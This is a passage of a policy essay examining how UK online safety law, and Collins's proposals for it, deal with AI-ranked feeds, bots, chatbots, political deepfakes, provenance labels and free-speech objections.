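In his summer 2025 article on Trump's AI plan, Collins worried about "AI-powered newsfeeds" that choose the information people see. Feeds have used machine learning for years, so this is mostly his older complaint in newer terms. Newer AI could make ranking more precise, since language models allow posts to be ranked by meaning as well as by clicks. But Piccardi's team used that ability to rank hostile posts lower, so the effect depends on what the company tells the system to look for.

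According to *The Mace* magazine's summary of Collins's March 2026 column, AI "turbocharges" social media. This could mean that AI ranks content more effectively, that it adds more fake material, or both.

Bots are programs that act automatically online. In the 2025 article, Collins wrote that "vast networks of bad bots" influence newsfeeds and are responsible for about 37% of global internet traffic. He gave no source. The 2025 *Bad Bot Report* by Imperva, a company that sells protection against bots, gives the same figure as an estimate for web traffic in 2024. Imperva counts automated requests to websites, such as attempts to break into accounts, copy a shop's prices or buy up tickets. The figure therefore doesn't measure political posting or show how far bots influence newsfeeds.

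Bots could still spread falsehoods in the way Collins fears. If a thousand fake accounts like and share a post, the platform may count this as real interest and show the post to more people. Generative AI makes such accounts cheaper to run and harder to spot, because each can post different text. But a campaign doesn't need bots, since the small group who sent so many of the Stop the Steal invitations were human organisers, some with several accounts each.

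Collins also worries about journalism. In the January 2024 speech he warned platforms against letting AI use articles from legitimate news organisations as training data to produce "generic copies". A newspaper pays a reporter to spend a week on a story and charges people to read it. The owner of an AI system trained on such work gives away the similar-looking articles it produces and sells advertisements beside them. Readers move to the free version, which Collins thinks is far less likely to be trustworthy, and the newspaper loses the income that paid for the reporting. He wanted rules requiring technology companies to pay news organisations fairly for their work.

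This is the most distinctive part of his case about AI, because it doesn't require anyone to intend to deceive. It also bears on his Facebook example, since a platform can only promote trusted news if somebody can still afford to produce it. He offered no figures for how many readers or how much advertising newspapers had lost to the copies. These would be hard to produce, because Facebook was already showing people less news over the same years, and either change could have caused a newspaper to lose readers in 2023.

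## Applying online safety duties and transparency rules to AI

Collins mostly wants existing law, usually the Online Safety Act, applied to AI. In March 2023, when the Act was still a bill, he told the Commons that it was one of the best examples of standards for AI because it would cover the tools that recommend posts on social media. The Act is harder to apply to chatbots and deepfakes.

### "You can't use AI to break the law"

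In his February 2025 article on the Paris summit, Collins wrote that the basic rule should be "you can't use AI to break the law", for example by failing safety or competition standards or copying somebody's copyright work. The rule creates no new offence. A threat is illegal whether a person or a chatbot writes it, and a lawful lie about a politician stays lawful when AI makes it more convincing. The rule also doesn't settle who is to blame when a user asks for something illegal and the software supplies it. Collins wanted companies to be accountable for "the machines they've created", so he would presumably hold the developer responsible as well as the user.

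Collins wrote that people from the big technology companies at the summit wanted future rules to be based on a consensus negotiated with them, "as if they themselves were sovereign entities". He argued that experience had shown governments could not leave such decisions to the people who build the products and profit from them.

Others in Paris preferred "tools not rules". Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, backed a project called Roost, which offers developers free software for detecting and reporting illegal material. Collins thought the idea had some appeal, "but only if developers take advantage of the options available". Free tools make it cheaper for companies to find illegal material but don't require them to look for it.

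Collins had gone further in spring 2023, in a data protection debate reproduced on Parallel Parliament. He said companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, so that users don't have to prove afterwards that a system harmed them, and should show the regulator what data they had gathered and how they used it. A few weeks earlier he had supported an AI "sandbox", where companies test new technology before releasing it. Together these ideas would put new duties on developers, whereas the Online Safety Act requires risk assessments only from the services it covers.

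### How the Act reaches AI content

The Act regulates types of service, whatever technology made the content. A ministerial answer of November 2025, also in Parallel Parliament, says the Act covers AI services if they let users share content with one another or search live websites. So if somebody makes a fake video with a standalone generator and posts it on Facebook, the Act covers how Facebook handles the video but not necessarily the generator.

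As online safety minister, Murray (2026) told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that the systems companies use to reduce risk must be proportionate. Companies must also act proactively against "priority offences", which according to *The Online Safety Act: An overview* (House of Commons Library, 2026) include terrorism and child sexual abuse.

The foreign interference offence is another priority offence, and the main way that disinformation comes under the Online Safety Act. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person can commit it by deceiving people on behalf of a foreign state in order to interfere in British politics. The fake video of George Freeman's defection could have been criminal if a Russian agency had commissioned it, but lawful if a local prankster had made it for fun. Facebook can't tell which by watching the video, so it needs evidence about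 who controls the account.

In January 2024 Collins said this evidence could come from intelligence reports. If a company receives a report about a network run by a hostile state and doesn't act, he said, the authorities can take action against the company. That makes the duty more workable, but only once somebody has traced the network, which can easily take longer than an election campaign.

Ofcom can fine companies that fail in their duties. It can also ask a court to make other businesses withdraw their services from an offending site or block access to it. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, Ofcom's head of online safety explained that the regulator can start the court process only while a site is still breaking the rules, and that it struggles to collect fines from overseas companies with no British assets (Griffiths, 2026). Griffiths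 suggested that Parliament might consider a new power to order urgent interim action, because going through a court is not especially fast. Ofcom also can't resolve individual complaints, so a candidate who finds a fake of herself online two days before polling can't expect Ofcom to get it removed.

Collins thinks Ofcom already has more power than it uses. In November 2026 he told the Communications and Digital Committee that Ofcom had denied that platforms have a proactive duty to scan for illegal content, although the Online Safety Act says they must prevent people from encountering it. He contrasted the Act with a new Canadian bill that expressly rules out a duty to scan. Lorna Woods, the law professor who helped devise the duty of care, said at the same session that Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act specifically mentions. If she is right, a general duty that doesn't mention deepfakes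 is unlikely to produce much action on them.

Two weeks later Murray laid a new code on proactive technology before Parliament. It may partly address Collins's complaint, but it concerns child abuse, terrorism and other serious illegal harms, so it does not cover lawful deepfakes of politicians.

### Where chatbots stand now

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, became widely known while the Online Safety Bill was still going through Parliament. In the Bill's last Commons debate in 2023, Collins said MPs had not discussed them at second reading, the first main debate on a bill, because "they were not live". He expected the Bill's principles to hold, because they dealt with services that let people share things with each other. But he admitted that nobody would know whether the Bill was future-proof until new technology tested it, and that Parliament might need to amend it.

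Collins was right about the amendments. Someone talking to a chatbot isn't sharing anything with other people, so the principle he relied on does not cover many chatbots. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a law firm's guide, explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and it does not generate pornography. The Act therefore covers chatbots that search the web, but usually not those that answer only from what they learned in training.

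The authorities took some time to agree on whether the Act covered generative AI. Westminster Brief's *Online Safety* records the chair of the Commons science committee saying that ministers and Ofcom had given the committee conflicting evidence on the question. In the March 2026 *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, the two ministers acknowledged that the Act was "uneven" in this area and proposed a power to amend it.

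The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). It allows ministers to make regulations to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that it also makes it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that generates certain prohibited content.

A power to make regulations does not itself put any duty on a chatbot company. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), a lawyer's analysis published on 9 November, still described bringing AI services fully into the Act as a plan.

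The regulations will also have to deal with intent, because many offences depend on what a person meant to do, and a chatbot has no intentions. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked the government to remove the need to prove human intent for AI-generated content. Intent is difficult to establish in foreign interference, for example, if a chatbot repeats a Russian falsehood from its training data, because the user may have asked an innocent question and the developer may not have known the falsehood was there.

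Even with that change, the power would cover only illegal content. If a chatbot mistakenly gave thousands of voters the wrong polling date, some might miss the vote, but the error would probably not break any criminal law.

### What Collins wants companies to disclose

Collins's transparency proposals come mostly from the same 2023 debate. He complained that regulators had relied on technology companies to tell them what was possible. For example, companies warned that sharing too much data could break the encryption that keeps messages private, but would not say what data they gathered or how they spotted illegal use. He said the Bill would give Ofcom the right to see this information.

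Collins doubted that Ofcom would have all the expertise it needed, so he wanted it to widely use its power to appoint outside experts to investigate on its behalf. The minister, Paul Scully, agreed that it could. Collins also supported giving academic researchers access to company data, but he said it "cannot be a free-for-all" and that researchers should have to apply. Such access would help outsiders check what a platform has shown people.

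Collins suggested a special committee of MPs and peers to provide continuing scrutiny, because the work was more than any one departmental committee could manage. Scully replied that the existing committees had extra capacity. The Communications and Digital Committee is now examining whether the Act has made people safer. This single inquiry covers part of what Collins wanted but does not provide permanent scrutiny.

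Most of these proposals extend his argument about platforms. They concern AI in his broad sense, because Ofcom could use them to find out how a recommendation tool chooses posts, but they would apply to generative AI only where the Act covers the service. Only the proposals for disclosing training data and testing before release deal directly with AI developers. Disclosure wouldn't help voters judge whether a video was real, though it could help musicians find out whether a company had used their songs. Testing might be more useful for elections if it checked how readily a generator produces fakes of real candidates, but Collins did not suggest that test.

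### What remains for a lawful falsehood

In January 2024 Collins said the Act was essential for making sure Ofcom held companies to account for promoting known sources of conspiracy theories and disinformation. His claim is broadly right for networks run by foreign states, but not for most domestic conspiracy theories.

An earlier version of the Bill gave the largest platforms duties over content that was legal but harmful to adults. The government dropped those duties in late 2022, soon after Collins left office. Ofcom can still act if a conspiracy theorist's posts contain something illegal, such as a threat. But a post telling adults that a vaccine contains microchips is usually lawful, and platforms have no general duty to stop recommending it.

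A company's own terms of service offer some protection. Collins told the Commons that Ofcom would be able to find out whether companies enforced their terms, and the Act requires the largest platforms to apply them consistently. If a platform bans vaccine falsehoods and then promotes them, Ofcom could eventually have grounds to intervene. The Commons Library does not expect the Act to be fully in operation until mid-2027. But the company writes the terms and can relax them, and Meta found no breach in the Freeman video.

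The Commons science committee reached a similar conclusion in its July 2025 report. It heard that even a fully implemented Act would have made little difference to the misleading posts that contributed to the riots of summer 2024, after a teenager murdered three girls in Southport. Beyond the Vote (2026) summarises a letter in which the committee said the government had accepted almost all the report's conclusions but almost none of its recommendations. The committee asked ministers to reconsider. It called for more transparency about algorithms and a requirement for technology companies to provide data, which is close to what Collins wanted in 2023.

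The law is only a little stricter on political deepfakes. Mortimer (2026) reports in *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians* that only sexualised ones would be likely to be illegal under the Online Safety Act. A politician could sue for defamation over other deepfakes, but that is expensive and the maker is often anonymous. Mortimer found no sign that anyone had been prosecuted for malicious communications over a political deepfake. Freeman went to the Metropolitan Police, who told him the video did not meet the legal test for a crime.

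The Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it an offence to publish a statement you know to be false about a candidate withdrawing, if you do it to help another candidate win. A British version of the Connolly video could therefore be a crime, just as a typed message saying the same thing would be. But Parliament did not make this a priority offence in 2023, so platforms have no special duty to look for it, and a prosecution after polling day would not restore lost votes.

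### The refused ban

Parliament has had a chance to fill this gap with the Representation of the People Bill, now before the Lords, which changes the rules for British elections. Full Fact complained in *Political deepfakes* that the Bill did not address deepfakes and risked being a missed opportunity. At the end of November 2026, several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fakes of politicians and candidates. Mortimer reports that the government refused, saying there was no "reliable" way to tell what is real online.

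This is a good reason not to make platforms remove every AI fake automatically, because software that wrongly labels a real recording as fake could suppress true information during a campaign. It is a weaker reason not to create a criminal offence, since a court can hear witnesses and examine the suspect's computer instead of relying on detection software. Establishing that Freeman was still a Conservative, for example, didn't require software. A supposed secret recording of a private conversation would be much harder to check, as the Starmer case showed, but courts often deal with offences that are easier to prove in some cases than in others.

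Ministers had higher hopes for detection a year earlier. In December 2025 an MP asked what the government was doing about non-sexual deepfakes, and the reply in Parallel Parliament described tools for detecting AI-generated media as "key to tackling a range of AI risks". If those tools are still unreliable, the case for a law that works without them is stronger.

Canada took a different approach in June 2026, when it banned "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures, with exemptions for parody and satire (Nichols, 2026, *Canada bans "sophisticated deepfakes" of political figures*). The exemptions will be hard to apply, because a joke can fool people once someone reposts it without context. A ban would also do little about makers who live abroad or whom nobody can identify. But it would give the police a reason to investigate a case like Freeman's, and platforms a clearer reason to remove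 the video.

### Provenance labels

The European Union relies more on disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers of generative AI to mark their systems' output so that other software can recognise it. People who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for satire and art. These visible notices and hidden marks are provenance labels, which record how a piece of media was made.

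Developers can even watermark text. A language model selects each word, or piece of a word, from several likely ones, and the developer can make it slightly favour some of them in a hidden pattern. No single sentence looks odd, but software given the pattern can detect it in a long enough passage.

The technology policy writer Mike Masnick attacked the rules in August 2026 in Techdirt's *deepfakes* archive. He argued that the EU was responding to a threat that "never really materialized" and that the rules would mostly hurt people who use AI properly. For example, if a man who struggles with written English uses a chatbot to tidy up a truthful letter to his council, the mark shows that he used AI, and the reader may trust him less. Propagandists can avoid the mark by writing lies themselves.

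Masnick's claim about the threat fits the evidence on election results better than the evidence on confusion and abuse. But his other point applies to labels generally, because a label shows how a video was made, not whether it is true. People who want to deceive will also look for software that adds no mark. Viewers like those Spring described, who already knew the videos were AI-generated, learn nothing new from a label.

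Labels would be more useful against careless sharing. A voter who sees "made with AI" on a video of a candidate withdrawing has good reason to check it before sharing it. But if people come to expect labels, they may trust an unlabelled fake more than they do now.

### The free speech objection

If Parliament did give platforms a duty not to promote disinformation, the platforms would in practice have to decide what was false, often within minutes and without a judge. A company could face a large fine for promoting a falsehood but would lose very little by hiding something true, so it would hide anything doubtful. If the minister in the bribery example dismissed a genuine recording as AI two days before an election, the safest choice for the company would be to hide it. Voters would then not hear the recording, even though the journalist who released it had broken no law. Some of the politicians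 who wrote the rules would also be standing for re-election.

Smith makes this argument on legal grounds, writing that both platforms and the users whose posts they remove must be able to predict what the law requires of them. A vague duty fails this test even if its aims are good. He also points out that the Act covers far more than the large social networks. The government estimated that it would apply to 25,000 British providers, 80% of which had fewer than ten employees. A volunteer who runs a local discussion forum can't employ a team to decide which political claims are true.

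In an April 2025 article for The New World, Collins called the idea that digital regulation attacks free speech a "myth", spread largely by allies of the big technology companies. He wrote that the British, Australian and European rules make platforms liable for illegal activity that they host and promote. His main example was a stabbing at a church in Sydney in April 2024, which the police treated as terrorism. Australia's regulator ordered platforms to remove footage of the attack. X would only block the footage within Australia, and won a court case against having to remove it worldwide. The Southport murderer searched for videos of the Sydney stabbing about 40 minutes before he left home to carry out his attack.

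This is a serious answer about violent footage, but it doesn't address platforms removing lawful posts to be safe, or whether one country's regulator should decide what the rest of the world can watch, which was the question in the Australian case. Collins's article also doesn't discuss a different problem that followed Southport, the false claims about the killer that helped to start the riots. Smith's argument about predictable law doesn't depend on whether technology companies like it.

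The reply also conflicts with what Collins said in January 2024. It is difficult to argue both that the Act is no threat to free speech because it deals with illegal activity and that it makes companies answer for promoting lawful conspiracy theories.

His distinction between speech and promotion offers a better answer, especially if the rules concern how a service works and not which opinions it carries. Woods told the Lords that services are "not neutral as to content and behaviours" and that companies control their design. Facebook's daily limit on group invitations, for instance, slowed the growth of Stop the Steal, and nobody at the company had to judge whether the election was stolen. A duty to consider such limits would threaten lawful speech much less than a duty to suppress falsehoods would. But the limits would also slow honest campaigns, and Parliament would have to extend the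 Act to apply the duty to lawful political content.
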